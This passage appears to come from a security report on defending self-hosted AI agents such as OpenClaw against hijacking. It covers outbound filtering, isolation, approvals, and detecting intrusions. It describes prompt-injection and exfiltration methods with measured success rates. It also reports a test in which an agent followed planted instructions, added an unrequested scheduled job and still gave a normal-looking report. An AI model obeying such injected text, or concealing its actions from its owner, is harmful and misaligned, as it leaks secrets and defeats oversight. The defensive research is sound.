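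Ready-made lists of allowed sites tend to be broad. By default, NemoClaw adds several public software and model registries to the basic list, and an attacker can publish on such sites too. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Balanced" preset for agents that allows code-hosting sites and common cloud services, where an attacker can rent space. Docker's "Locked Down" preset blocks even the model provider, so the agent can't do anything until the owner adds that address.

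### Rules that the agent can't change

An allow-list is of little use if a hijacked agent can edit or bypass it. OpenClaw's *Network proxy* explains how to send the program's web traffic through a proxy that the owner runs, and calls the proxy's list of destinations "the actual security boundary". This covers OpenClaw's own connections, but other programs, including those the agent starts from the command line, may connect directly.

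The owner therefore needs a firewall rule that lets only the proxy reach the internet. The proxy should run under an account the agent can't use, or better, on another machine. If everything is on one server, an attacker who gains the administrator account can remove both the proxy and the firewall. A firewall that the hosting company runs outside the rented machine would still work, though these usually filter by address and port, not by domain name.

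OpenClaw's own settings are a weak place to set network restrictions, because the one-click attack used the gateway's settings to move commands out of their container. According to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*, commands inside the container have no outgoing network access by default. But the container is itself off by default, and even when it is on, the gateway needs its own connections to the model and the chat service.

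The stronger design separates the part that needs the internet from the part that runs commands. On METR's platform for testing AI models, a trusted process makes all the model requests, and the environment where the agent runs commands has no model key and can contact only listed destinations.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes a system for testing coding agents, explains that letting an agent connect to its model provider's address allows more than requests to the model. Providers also offer file storage, web search and code execution through the same address. An agent could use the provider's web search to read pages that its own machine can't reach, and that traffic would never pass through the owner's proxy. The paper's system puts a relay between the agent and the provider. The relay adds the API key itself and by default forwards only requests for the model to produce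 text.

### Names, internal addresses and caps

To contact a named site, a machine first asks a DNS server for the site's numeric address. Most firewalls filter by address, which works poorly for large services because their addresses change often. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents in large groups of containers, concludes that the rules have to use names. But OpenClaw's advice on proxies warns against lists of names unless the owner fully trusts the path by which names become addresses, since someone who controls the DNS answer can point a permitted name at another machine.

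A careful proxy can handle both concerns. It looks up the host name itself and checks the numeric address before connecting. The proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* refuses permitted names that lead to internal addresses and encrypted connections that name a different host.

Looking up a domain name can itself send data out. The lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner, so a machine that may look up any name can send out small amounts of data without connecting to any site. Allowing only the proxy to make lookups, and only for names on the list, closes this route too. GreyNoise recommends blocking lookups for certain testing domains after it saw somebody try to make its Ollama decoys contact outside servers. It recorded 1,688 sessions in 48 hours around Christmas. GreyNoise thinks researchers or bounty hunters were probably responsible, but a criminal could use the same method to confirm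 that an attack worked.

Two internal destinations need explicit blocks. The first is the credential service that many cloud companies run at a fixed internal address, where any program on the server can request the server's own access keys. The second is the home network, if the agent runs at home, because a hijacked agent could otherwise reach the router, the cameras and the family's laptops. OpenClaw's list of addresses to block includes both. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. The design lets the agent that audits the others contact the credential service, which adds to the power of an agent that Maiti already calls the most valuable target in the group.

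Traffic caps limit abuse even when the destination is allowed. In Datadog's test, the NadMesh malware tried to open about 190 connections a second. A cap of 60 new connections a minute would have let through about half a percent of them. Caps do little against mining, which needs only one connection and very little data.

### A policy for an agent that handles mail and a calendar

Suppose an agent on a VPS answers mail, keeps a calendar and takes orders from its owner over Telegram. Its policy could be:

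- **Incoming:** only the owner's tunnel.
- **Outgoing:** only the model provider, the mail service, the calendar service and Telegram. The firewall refuses and logs everything else.
- **Commands:** programs that the agent starts have no network connection.
- **Logins:** a relay outside the agent's reach holds the keys. It forwards only text requests to the model provider, uses only the owner's mail and calendar accounts, and accepts Telegram messages only from the owner.
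- **Name lookups:** only the proxy makes them, and only for the listed services.
- **Mail:** the firewall closes all mail ports, because the relay uses the mail service's web interface. The relay sends at most 30 messages a day and holds any message to a new address until the owner approves it.
- **Internal addresses:** no access to the credential service or to private networks.
- **Volume:** at most 60 new connections a minute and 200 megabytes of uploads a day.
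- **Updates:** the owner opens the software sites when installing updates and closes them afterwards.

The numbers are guesses at what a busy household needs, and a week of logs would give better ones. The rule about recipients matters because a list of destinations treats a reply to a colleague and a message to a thief the same when both go through the same mail service. *Environment Steering* (2026) argues that if the owner's request names the recipient, a rule that allows only that recipient keeps private data from an attacker whatever the message contains. That isn't possible when the agent has to take the address from a document, such as a bill, so the rule should then accept an address only from a document the owner pointed to.

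The table shows how the policy affects each job an attacker might want done. The last column shows the effect if the agent may also browse the whole web through the proxy, with the same caps.

| Job | Mail and calendar only | Reason | With open browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Stops | The miner can't reach a mining pool or other infected machines | Slows, if the proxy can recognize and refuse miner traffic |
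| Scanning and attacking | Stops | No route to other people's machines | Slows, limited to websites and to the cap |
| Spam sent directly from the server | Stops | No route to other mail servers | Stops |
| Spam from the owner's mailbox | Slows | Daily limit, approval of new addresses | Slows |
| Relaying traffic as a proxy | Stops | The tunnel can't reach the attacker's customers | Slows |
| Flooding | Stops | No route to the target | Slows, through the cap |
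| Scraping | Stops | Target sites are not on the list | Slows, through the cap |
| Orders from a web page | Stops | The page is not on the list | Misses |
| Orders hidden in mail or invitations | Misses | Reading them is the agent's job | Misses |

"Stops" means the attacker gets nothing from the job, but malware may still be running, and a miner without a pool can still keep the processor busy. All the entries assume that the attacker hasn't taken over the proxy or the firewall. If the attacker has, the policy no longer restricts any of these jobs.

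Some cases from earlier in the year would have failed under this policy. HiddenLayer's planted heartbeat and ClawSwarm's half-hourly check-ins each depended on a server that would not be on the list. A list of destinations alone would not have stopped Zenity Labs from connecting an agent to an extra chat account, because the chat service was permitted. The relay uses only the owner's account and listens only to the owner, so it would refuse that connection.

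Email is the weakest part of these restrictions. A limit of 30 messages a day still lets a fraudster send 900 a month to the owner's contacts. An attacker can also keep sending the agent instructions by email. The rule limiting recipients makes it harder for the attacker to get anything back, but the agent can still follow an instruction to delete the week's appointments without replying.

#### When the agent has to browse

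An agent that researches purchases or follows the news has to contact sites its owner can't list in advance. With that access, most jobs in the last column change from "stops" to "slows", and the agent can read instructions from any page.

One compromise is to let the agent browse openly but only read pages. NemoClaw lets owners limit a group of sites to requests that fetch pages. This blocks uploads and most purchases, but a hijacked agent can still send data out by putting it in the address of a page it requests. The attack that Lan and colleagues tested sent out a secret key this way.

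Another option is to run two agents, one that browses but has no access to mail, stored passwords or the other agent's files, and one that handles mail but can't browse. An attacker who takes over the browsing agent gets a machine that can scrape and scan slowly but has few secrets to steal. The owner has to copy results from one agent to the other, and text copied from the browsing agent can still contain an injected instruction.

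Even with a short list, many permitted services let anyone with an account store text. The proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* can detect where a connection goes but not what it contains, so allowing a site allows everything on it. PoeLLM found its control servers through GitHub, which many owners would have on their lists. Code-hosting sites, shared documents and public forums are therefore riskier to allow than a service that shows the agent only the owner's own data.

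### What filtering has achieved in tests

In the most direct measurement, Lan and colleagues put a secret key in the text that a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, was working from. They then asked the model to summarize a web page that contained an instruction to send the key to an outside server. They tried each defense 30 times.

| Defense | Agent tried to send the key | Key left the machine |
|---|---|---|
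| None | 100% | 100% |
| Rule in the base instructions | 67% | 67% |
| Labels marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Rule and labels together | 57% | 57% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |

The last row is zero because the attacker's server was not on the list. The agent tried to send the key in every one of those runs, and the list blocked every attempt. The rule and labels depended on the model complying, and more than half of the attacks got past the two combined.

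In the main series of 480 runs, 95% of the successful attacks left no trace in the answer the user saw. When the page told the agent to send the key in four pieces, the share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. Splitting the key helps an attacker get past filters that search for secrets, but not past a list that restricts destinations.

The researchers tested one weak model that already had the secret key, a setup that favored the attacker. They did not test whether lookups could leak the key, and they concede that an attacker could go through a trusted site that had been compromised. One of their other results is hard to interpret. The agent never tried to send the key when a filter looked for random-seeming text, although a filter that checks finished requests should not change what the model attempts. They suggest that the model avoided such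 text because of the filter, but they do not show how it could have known the filter was there.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested complete products. They installed OpenClaw, two lighter or more security-minded alternatives (Nanobot and IronClaw), and NemoClaw on separate virtual machines, mostly with recommended settings. A monitor in the operating system recorded what each agent did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

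Only NemoClaw, which refuses unlisted destinations, stopped the agent from fetching any web address the attacker chose. IronClaw has a list of permitted addresses for some of its tools but still failed, probably because, as Pirch and colleagues warn, filtering one route leaves an attacker free to use another. All four agents failed the second network test, in which an outsider got the agent to message people it had no reason to contact. NemoClaw had to allow Telegram for the agent to work, and its list had no rule about who could receive messages. NemoClaw's failure is the best evidence for adding such a rule.

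#### What strict rules cost

*Permission Denied* (2026) measured how strict rules affect coding agents. Under the strictest policy, 675 of 2,051 trials had at least one blocked action. Outgoing traffic was the most common cause, and the 500 trials where it was blocked averaged 10.5 refused connections each. Five of the 88 tasks with complete records accounted for half of all blocked actions. An agent that mostly sorts mail would probably be blocked less often, because it downloads much less than one that builds software.

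There is little other research. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey published in July, found only one paper on controlling outgoing traffic. Maiti describes 90 days of hardening but doesn't give attack rates from before and after. In March, the company was still moving to a design with individual allow-lists, and its servers filtered lookups and logged outgoing connections. No one appears to have measured how well outbound filtering works on personal agents that criminals have hijacked.

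### What hosting companies block

Hosting companies block mail ports without the owner having to do anything, because spam from one customer can get a whole range of addresses onto blocklists. Port 25 carries mail between mail servers. Ports 465 and 587 carry mail that customers send by logging in to a mail provider.

The policies below come from DigitalOcean's *Why is SMTP blocked?*, Hostman's *Automatically Blocked Ports*, Datalix's *Email Sending from KVM Servers*, HostRound's *Blocked ports on Cloud Servers* and the help pages of Vultr and xneelo. Hetzner's policy comes from its FAQ, as quoted in the forum thread *Ports blocked (Hetzner cloud server)*.

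| Host | Outgoing mail ports blocked by default | Can a customer lift the block? |
|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 25, 465, 587 | It recommends an outside mail service instead |
| Hostman | 25, 465, 587, 2525 | Yes, after a review |
| Hetzner | 25, 465 | On request, after a month and a first paid invoice |
| Vultr | 25 | On request |
| Datalix | 25 | On request, usually after 30 days |
| HostRound | 25 | Only on fully managed servers |
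| xneelo | 25 | No |

Blocking only port 25 stops a hijacked server from delivering spam directly to recipients' mail servers, but a criminal with a stolen mail login can still send through that account's mail provider on port 465 or 587. Google Cloud leaves both ports open. DigitalOcean closed them in March 2025, according to its *SMTP ports 465 and 587 are now blocked on Droplets* (2025). A server at DigitalOcean or Hostman would probably have failed the Gmail test that PCPJack's operator ran on hijacked machines. DigitalOcean is one of the most common hosts for exposed OpenClaw instances, so many of these agents already run on servers that are poor at sending spam.

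These blocks don't stop all outgoing mail. Ghost, a publishing platform, tells customers at DigitalOcean to use an alternative port that their mail provider accepts and the host leaves open. An agent that sends through a mail service's web interface doesn't use the mail ports, so the host sees only ordinary encrypted web traffic.

Some hosts also block ports used in floods. Hostman closes three on every new server, citing floods and other attacks, and HostRound permanently closes several. In one common kind of flood, the attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers, which send much larger replies to the victim. Closing the ports used for these requests blocks this method, but a hijacked server can still send traffic directly to a website.

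### Network operators that block control servers

Companies that carry internet traffic between networks can cut bots off from their control server without involving the machines' owners. Help Net Security reports that Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research team, has blocked traffic to and from PoeLLM's control servers. Black Lotus Labs had announced a similar block across all of Lumen's network against two services that sell access to hijacked machines as proxies.

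Such a block helps thousands of owners who will never hear of the botnet. But it affects only traffic that crosses that company's network, and the company has to repeat it whenever the criminals move to a new server, as PoeLLM's operator often did. The block also leaves the malware on infected machines, so the bots can start receiving commands again once they reach a new server.

Filtering a botnet's control traffic may not work if the infected devices use Tor, a network that hides where a connection is going. Marco (2026) asked about this on a North American network engineers' mailing list in January 2026, after another subscriber recommended a Lumen filtering service. An agent that takes its orders from a page on a popular site causes a similar problem, because no network operator will block GitHub or a large mail service over a few planted texts. Only the company that runs the site can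 remove the page or close the account.

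## How much do isolation and limited permissions help?

Network rules limit what a hijacked agent can contact. Isolation limits what it can read and change on the machine, and permissions limit which of the owner's accounts it can use. All three work even when the model is following somebody else's instructions.

### What OpenClaw leaves open by default

OpenClaw's current defaults restrict who may talk to the agent much more than what the agent may do afterwards. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an ordinary installation keeps the gateway on the machine's internal address, answers most unknown senders with a pairing code instead of processing their messages, and accepts group chats only from an allow-list.

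The sandbox, which runs the agent's commands in a container, is off. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that commands run directly on the gateway's machine without prompting the owner. The developers call this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" in OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. They also take no action on reports of prompt injection unless the attack gets past a login, a policy or the sandbox, which is probably another reason so few of the project's advisories concern text that the model reads.

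By default, an agent can send messages across all its connected chat services, and agents that share a gateway can read each other's conversations. If the model obeys a single sentence planted in an email, the attacker can run anything the agent's account is allowed to run. Zheng and colleagues cite a test by Shan and colleagues in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios.

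### Layers of isolation, and what gets past each one

**A separate machine** keeps a hijacked agent away from the documents and saved browser passwords on the owner's laptop. The attacker still gets the machine's processor, its internet address and every key stored on it. PoeLLM and NadMesh took these same things from their victims, so a separate machine protects the owner much more than it hinders a botnet.

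**A non-administrator account** stops an intruder from changing the firewall or system files, but the intruder can still mine cryptocurrency, scan other machines or copy the agent's keys. Johann Rehberger, who built the Agent Commander control server, runs OpenClaw this way on a dedicated machine so that the agent can do most things but can't easily damage the system.

**A container** gives programs their own view of files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host. OpenClaw's sandbox container has no network connection by default, can't modify its own system files, and doesn't inherit the host's environment variables, where many owners keep keys. Only the agent's tools run inside it. The gateway, which handles the chat connections, stays on the host, so a hijacked agent may still be able to send messages.

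Some settings weaken the container's isolation. An "elevated" mode runs commands outside the container, and the agent can read any host folder the owner connects to it. The short example in OpenClaw's documentation leaves the agent's main conversation out of the sandbox. Embrace The Red notes that the heartbeat typically runs in that conversation, so an owner who copies the example may leave the heartbeat, the least supervised part of the agent, running on the host.

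A flaw in the shared kernel could also let a program escape its container. Maiti's design for a healthcare company uses gVisor, which puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the shared one. According to Maiti, this adds 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and makes file reading 20 to 40% slower, which hardly matters when the model takes half a second to three seconds to answer.

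**A full virtual machine** has its own kernel, so an attacker has to break the virtualization software to get out. A VPS is already a virtual machine, but its isolation mainly protects the hosting company's other customers. The agent, the gateway and the keys are all inside the same VPS. To isolate the agent's commands from the gateway and keys, the owner has to run those commands on a second machine, which OpenClaw supports over SSH.

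**Separate mail and payment accounts** limit what the attacker can do in the owner's name. Rehberger gives the agent its own accounts and inboxes. Sharing a personal mailbox is especially risky because many other services send password resets there. If the agent has its own inbox and a prepaid card, the attacker can see only the mail the owner has forwarded and spend only the card's balance, but can still write to people from the agent's address.

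**Short-lived credentials** expire before a thief can do much with them. OpenClaw's "cloud workers" are disposable machines that receive new ten-minute credentials for each job and hold no lasting key for the model or GitHub. In Maiti's design, the agent never has the key, because a program running alongside it adds the key to each request. Either method would make it hard to resell stolen model keys. But an attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the usual channel, without a copy of the key, up to any limit the owner has set.

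### A contained agent can still work for an attacker

None of these layers takes away processor time or network access by itself. A cryptocurrency miner runs as well in a container as outside one if it can reach a mining pool. Scanners and traffic relays also run as well there if they have network access, and the container doesn't protect the people who receive their traffic.

The owner therefore has to combine isolation with an outbound allow-list and a limit on processor use. On a two-core server where mining brings in about a dollar a month, a half-core limit cuts that to about 25 cents, but it also slows down everything the agent does on the machine. OpenClaw's sandbox has no network access by default, which would prevent mining from inside the container.

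### Sixteen attacks on four platforms

Pirch and colleagues found that only NemoClaw blocked arbitrary web addresses, and they argue that an agent needs the protections of an operating system. They compare the model to an untrusted user of a shared computer, and say the software around it should check every request, as a kernel does, regardless of what the model has been persuaded to do.

They tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw, IronClaw (a rewrite that puts security first) and Nanobot, which keeps its core under 6,000 lines of code so that people can review it. In 11 of the attacks, someone allowed to message the agent asked it to do something harmful. The other five used a skill. The table shows how many attacks of each kind succeeded.

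| Aim of the attack | Tried | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected or downloaded commands | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Read or change the data of other users or skills, or the agent's memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reach the agent's code, settings or secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contact unapproved people or websites | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tamper with logs or evade the security audit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
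| **Total** | **16** | **16** | **7** | **7** | **11** |

The best evidence for sandboxing is the row on code, settings and secrets. All five attacks in that row worked on OpenClaw, which ran without a sandbox, but only 2 of 15 worked on the other three platforms.

Comparing OpenClaw with NemoClaw, which is OpenClaw with added restrictions, comes closest to a before-and-after test. The restrictions stopped an attacker from rewriting the agent's code or settings, stealing two kinds of stored secret, and fetching any web page. A malicious skill could still overwrite the agent's memory and run a program it had downloaded. Those abilities are most of what a bot needs, apart from a connection to its operator.

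The totals exaggerate the differences between the products. The researchers switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default, because Nanobot's documentation recommends it, but they tested OpenClaw only with its sandbox off. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features. Attacks between users also matter little for an agent with one owner.

### What the healthcare deployment measured

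In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti combines gVisor, the program that holds the keys, outbound allow-lists and written rules for the model. The main measurement is an audit of the company's nine OpenClaw agents on 11 March 2026, carried out by one of the agents. It found four serious problems:

- One agent's startup file contained 12 credentials.
- On two machines, any user account could read the configuration file that held the agent's stored credentials.
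- Another startup file contained a key for Amazon's cloud service.

The company fixed all four that day, and six of the nine machines had no findings above low severity. Less serious findings about scattered password files remained open on two machines.

The audit shows how easily keys end up in readable files, even at a company with security staff, but it did not test whether an attacker could get past the defenses. Maiti claims in the abstract that the design addresses all eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, but counts only nine as directly addressed when comparing them. Nobody repeated the attacks to test this. The three generations of server that Maiti describes span only 34 days of what the paper calls a 90-day deployment, and gVisor and the program that holds the keys were still only planned, for a fourth generation.

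### Asking the owner before each command

OpenClaw can also ask the owner before running a command. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the owner can block all commands, allow only listed ones, or have the agent ask about anything not on the list. If nobody is available to answer, OpenClaw refuses the command by default. It also refuses to run an approved script if the file has changed since the approval. With these settings, a hijacked agent could not install malware while the owner was asleep, unless the owner's list already allowed the command it used.

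Approvals apply only to commands on the host, so they don't cover an email or chat message that the agent sends through its own tools. They also have the same weakness as filters that check a command's text, and they depend on the owner reading the request.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and 35 set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

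The rules worked worst. People chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 245 excessive actions in this group, 148 went ahead, 133 of them with a person's approval. Asking people about every action blocked about 20 percentage points more, but roughly two in five still went ahead. The test had no attacker, and it simulated only one day, so it can't show how people behave after months of prompts.

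Evidence on habit comes from a related task, reviewing AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer detailed comments. Better code could explain some of this, but approval rose with reviewers' experience rather than with calendar time, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects.

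Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a real preference. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In another 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining its effect. These reports come from people who suffered damage, so they don't show how common either problem is.

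Most agent products add to the problem by asking for approval too often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of 15 systems ask about individual commands or calls. Anthropic recommends a sandbox partly because commands that stay inside it need no approval. The owner can then keep approvals for a few decisions that are easy to understand, such as a payment, a message to a new address or a change to the agent's instruction files.

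### How much the choice of model matters

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* advises owners to use the newest and strongest model for any agent that can run tools, and not to let small or old models read mail from strangers. In the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), hidden instructions succeeded on OpenClaw in 65.0% of attempts with GPT-5.2, 59.1% with GPT-5.4 and 12.5% with Claude Opus 4.6. The results were similar when the models ran in their makers' own agent software, so the model seems to have mattered much more than the program around it.

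Pirch and colleagues repeated their attacks with other models. On OpenClaw, the number that succeeded fell from 16 with the open model Qwen3.5 to 5 with GPT-5.5, even without a sandbox. On IronClaw it fell only from 7 to 6. The researchers stress that the choice of model had a negligible effect on many of the attacks, which fits the IronClaw results but understates the change on OpenClaw. They didn't tailor the wording of their attacks to each model, as a real attacker could.

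If an attacker has planted instructions that the agent rereads at every heartbeat, a cheap model running the heartbeat has 48 chances a day to follow them, usually with nobody watching. Owners are most tempted to use a cheap model there, because the heartbeat usually finds nothing to do. A stronger model in the daytime chat doesn't help with those runs. Rehberger instead advises a less frequent heartbeat, and adds that the more often an agent carries out the malicious steps, the more they look like something the user wants.

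The tests of Claude Haiku 5.5 suggest that a cheap model isn't always an easy target. A weak model sometimes fails at the attacker's task too. In the legal tests, fewer attacks succeeded against the open model OSS-120B than against the GPT models because it tended to overlook the planted text, which isn't a reliable defense.

Even a strong model can't make up for a compromised file. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues on attacks that plant a backdoor in the agent's workspace over several steps. These attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, including on models that had resisted single injections.

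### What owners give up

Rehberger found that secure setups were still complicated in March 2026 and that basic uses broke as soon as sandboxing was on. OpenClaw's documentation gives some reasons. Without a network connection, the agent can't install software packages, and the standard container lacks Node, a program that many skills need. Owners can fix both problems, but the network access that makes a skill work also lets malware connect to its operator's server.

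Removing access to accounts reduces the agent's usefulness more, because that access is why people install it. An agent with only its own inbox can't tidy the owner's, and one without a payment method can't book a train. OpenClaw suggests having a separate agent without tools read untrusted text and pass on a summary, though Rehberger warns that the summary can still carry the attack.

A dedicated machine, a limited account, a current model, and separate accounts for jobs that don't need the owner's own add little inconvenience. Rehberger's setup is much the same. A sandbox is more trouble, but it is worth it for an agent that reads text from strangers, as most agents that handle mail do. An owner who still wants the agent to search ten years of personal mail and pay the bills has to let it do both, and a hijacker who gets past the other protections can then do both too.

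## How is a hijacked agent detected and cleaned up?

Isolation and network rules limit the damage from a hijacking, but the owner still has to notice it, which can take a while. On 17 December 2025 the hosting company Hetzner told a customer that an attack had come from the customer's server, which had been scanning addresses in Thailand. Hetzner asked for an explanation and warned that it might block the server in about four hours. Saunders (2025), in *I got hacked, my server started mining Monero this morning*, describes logging in and finding miners that had been running for ten days. The server ran ordinary web software, but the owner of an agent on a VPS could easily miss a hijacking in the same way.

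An owner can look for signs of hijacking in the machine, its network traffic, the agent's own records and the bills. Malware shows up mostly on the machine and in the traffic. An agent that takes orders through planted text may leave signs only in its records.

### The machine

A personal agent's server is mostly idle, so a processor that stays busy for hours is the clearest sign of a miner. Saunders's server had at most 20 users a day but a load average above 15, meaning that about 15 tasks were using or waiting for the processor at any moment. In *I got hacked, and that has uncovered all the things*, stfn describes catching a similar intrusion after about an hour because a monitoring dashboard showed every core at 100%. Saunders had the same dashboard software installed but never looked at it. An automatic alert after an hour of high load would be more useful than a graph.

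Some owners can find malware by asking an AI agent to look for it. In *How a Cryptominer Spent Two Days on My Server*, jeanfbrito had an agent investigate a sluggish home server, and within two minutes it found a miner in a forgotten container. However, that agent was not itself under suspicion.

A running program's name is weak evidence of whether it is malicious. Saunders's miner was called "javae", and in an intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the attacker's program had the same name as the Python interpreter. The folder a program runs from is a better clue, since both of these ran from the temporary folder, and long-running services don't normally run from there.

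Scheduled jobs, login keys and user accounts are the most important things to check, because an intruder can add new ones to get back in. They also rarely change. An owner can list them when setting up the server, save the list on another computer and compare it with what is on the server every week.

*ClawGuard* (2026) points out that an intruder with full control of a machine can forge its activity records and blind the programs that collect them, and proposes monitoring the machine from outside through its electromagnetic signals. Customers of a data centre can't do that, but they can use the hosting company's own graph of processor load, which the intruder also can't falsify.

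### The network

The main signs in network traffic are repeated contact with one unfamiliar address, a burst of connections to many new ones, and unexpected mail. Port numbers help less, because miners and control servers often use the same port as encrypted web traffic. If a personal agent doesn't browse the web, it contacts only a handful of services, so its owner can read a week's list of destinations in a few minutes. If there is an outbound allow-list, the log of refused connections is even shorter.

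Spam from the owner's own mailbox won't stand out in such a list, so the owner also has to check the sent folder and look for bounced messages. In February guidance, Microsoft (2026) also recommends looking for agent programs that have started accepting connections, which can mean that a control panel is open to outsiders.

### The agent's own records

The first forensic study of OpenClaw, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), examined what the software leaves on disk. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual Linux machine, performed one action at a time and compared the disk before and after. The session transcript was the richest source. It contains the exact request, output and time of every tool call, and whether an error occurred.

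The transcript contains much more than the owner sees in the chat, so a hijacking may not show in the chat. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted misleading instructions in an OpenClaw workspace and asked for a health check. The agent did the check but also created a scheduled job that nobody had requested, and its report looked normal. Asking an agent whether it has done anything odd is therefore a poor test.

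Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for actions that no user message preceded. The history of scheduled runs helps to find them. A tool call that appears in the program's log but not in the transcript may mean somebody has edited the transcript. When an agent hands work to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the task as a user's message, so an order the owner never gave can look like the owner's.

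Monitoring the agent's files for changes works best on its operating rules, personality and skills, which should rarely change, and worst on its daily notes, which change every day. HEARTBEAT.md falls in between. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited that file. The owner has to read each change to it, but this takes seconds because planted heartbeat instructions are in ordinary language. Comparing files with a saved copy also catches edits made by malware, which the transcripts miss because they cover only what the agent did with its own tools.

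Log scanning can also be automated. *ClawKeeper* (2026) describes a daily scan that went through 228 recorded events and found a chat message urging the agent to drop its security restrictions and open a private key file. That message was blatant, so the example doesn't show whether the scan would detect an instruction that reads like a routine setup step.

### The bills

Model spending can reveal that a key was stolen even if the theft left no trace on the server. OpenClaw's transcripts include the cost of each reply and the number of tokens (the units providers use to charge for text). If the provider's bill is much higher than the total in the transcripts, somebody else is probably using the key. The comparison works best when the agent has its own key. The owner should also set a spending limit, as Microsoft advises for model gateways.

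Bandwidth charges and abuse notices point to scanning, floods or relayed traffic. Owners should read such notices the day they arrive. A miner and a crawler infected a server belonging to StudioCMS, a software project, probably by 18 December. Its host, Hostinger, appears to have flagged a malicious file on 19 December, but the team was busy with other work. The project got its sites back on 3 January, after Hostinger had restricted the server's resources.

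### Darktrace's case, step by step

In June 2026 the security company Darktrace watched an intrusion into an AI system almost entirely through network and cloud records. The target was a rented server at Amazon named LiteLLM-Proxy, apparently a model gateway, with permission to use Amazon's model service, Bedrock. Arribas Lopez (2026), in *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface*, gives the sequence:

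1. The server accepted SSH connections from any address on the internet. Before the mining began, outside machines, mostly one of them, made a large number of connection attempts. Many lasted only seconds, which suggests password guessing.
2. On 12 June the server downloaded 3.42 MB over an unencrypted web connection from an address that appears to host XMRig, the Monero miner that Akamai's attacker also used.
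3. A few minutes later it connected to a mining pool over port 443, the ordinary port for encrypted web traffic, and kept returning to it.
4. Darktrace's software raised an alarm for mining, and its analysts alerted the customer. The server later went offline.
5. On 13 June a different account in the same cloud environment asked Amazon how much mail it was allowed to send. It had not done so in at least three months, and the request came from an address in Vietnam. The account also tried, and failed, to use Amazon's models, and attempted to create a new user with a meaningless name.

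The destination, the number of connections and the absence of similar past traffic revealed the miner. Its use of port 443 was not suspicious, and a firewall that allowed all web traffic would have let it through.

Darktrace had no logs from inside the server, so it could not tell whether any of the login attempts succeeded or how the miner started. Password guessing is a plausible way in, but the evidence doesn't rule out another route. Darktrace found no evidence linking the intrusion to the published flaws in LiteLLM.

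Without the missing logs, it is also unclear whether the events of the two days are connected. The second account used a long-lasting access key. If a copy of that key was on the gateway, the miner's operator could have taken it, and server logs might have shown someone reading the file. Arribas Lopez concludes that the evidence can't establish a link. The mail check is consistent with what a spammer would want to know before using a stolen account, and it happened after the most obvious problem had been discovered. If an owner removes a miner without investigating further, a thief may still have a working key.

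### Three intrusions that Microsoft investigated

The signs varied widely among the intrusions that Microsoft reported in August 2026. One was into a LiteLLM gateway, probably through the same two flaws that PoeLLM's operator used. The others were into RAGFlow, which lets a model search a collection of documents, and Kestra, which runs automated workflows.

| Software | What the intruder did | Where it could have shown |
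|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Stole model keys and a database login, copied more keys from the database, prepared the server for mining, added an SSH key | Commands started by the gateway, processor load, new login key, regular contact with an unknown server |
| RAGFlow | Changed the startup files so that every newly entered model key also went to the intruder | Changed program files, one odd outgoing request several days earlier |
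| Kestra | Read passwords belonging to other containers, ran a miner, kept collected data in Kestra's own storage | Processor load, contact with a mining pool, an unfamiliar workflow |

The RAGFlow case is the most worrying for someone who monitors only processor use, because Microsoft saw no miner there. The intruder wanted keys, and copying a key takes almost no computing power. The odd request went to a testing service of the kind whose domains GreyNoise advises blocking, and a log of DNS lookups might have revealed it before the intruder could run any code.

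To stay on the machine in the LiteLLM case, the intruder used the login key, set up scheduled jobs, and marked some files so that an ordinary delete command would fail. A file that even the administrator can't delete that way is by itself a strong sign of a break-in, since few owners use that setting.

Microsoft warns that a single match for one of its searches may come from ordinary administration. It gives more weight to combinations, such as a gateway that starts a command line, reads stored passwords and then contacts an unknown address. Many agents, unlike most model gateways, have legitimate reasons to do all of this.

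### Why ordinary work looks like an attack

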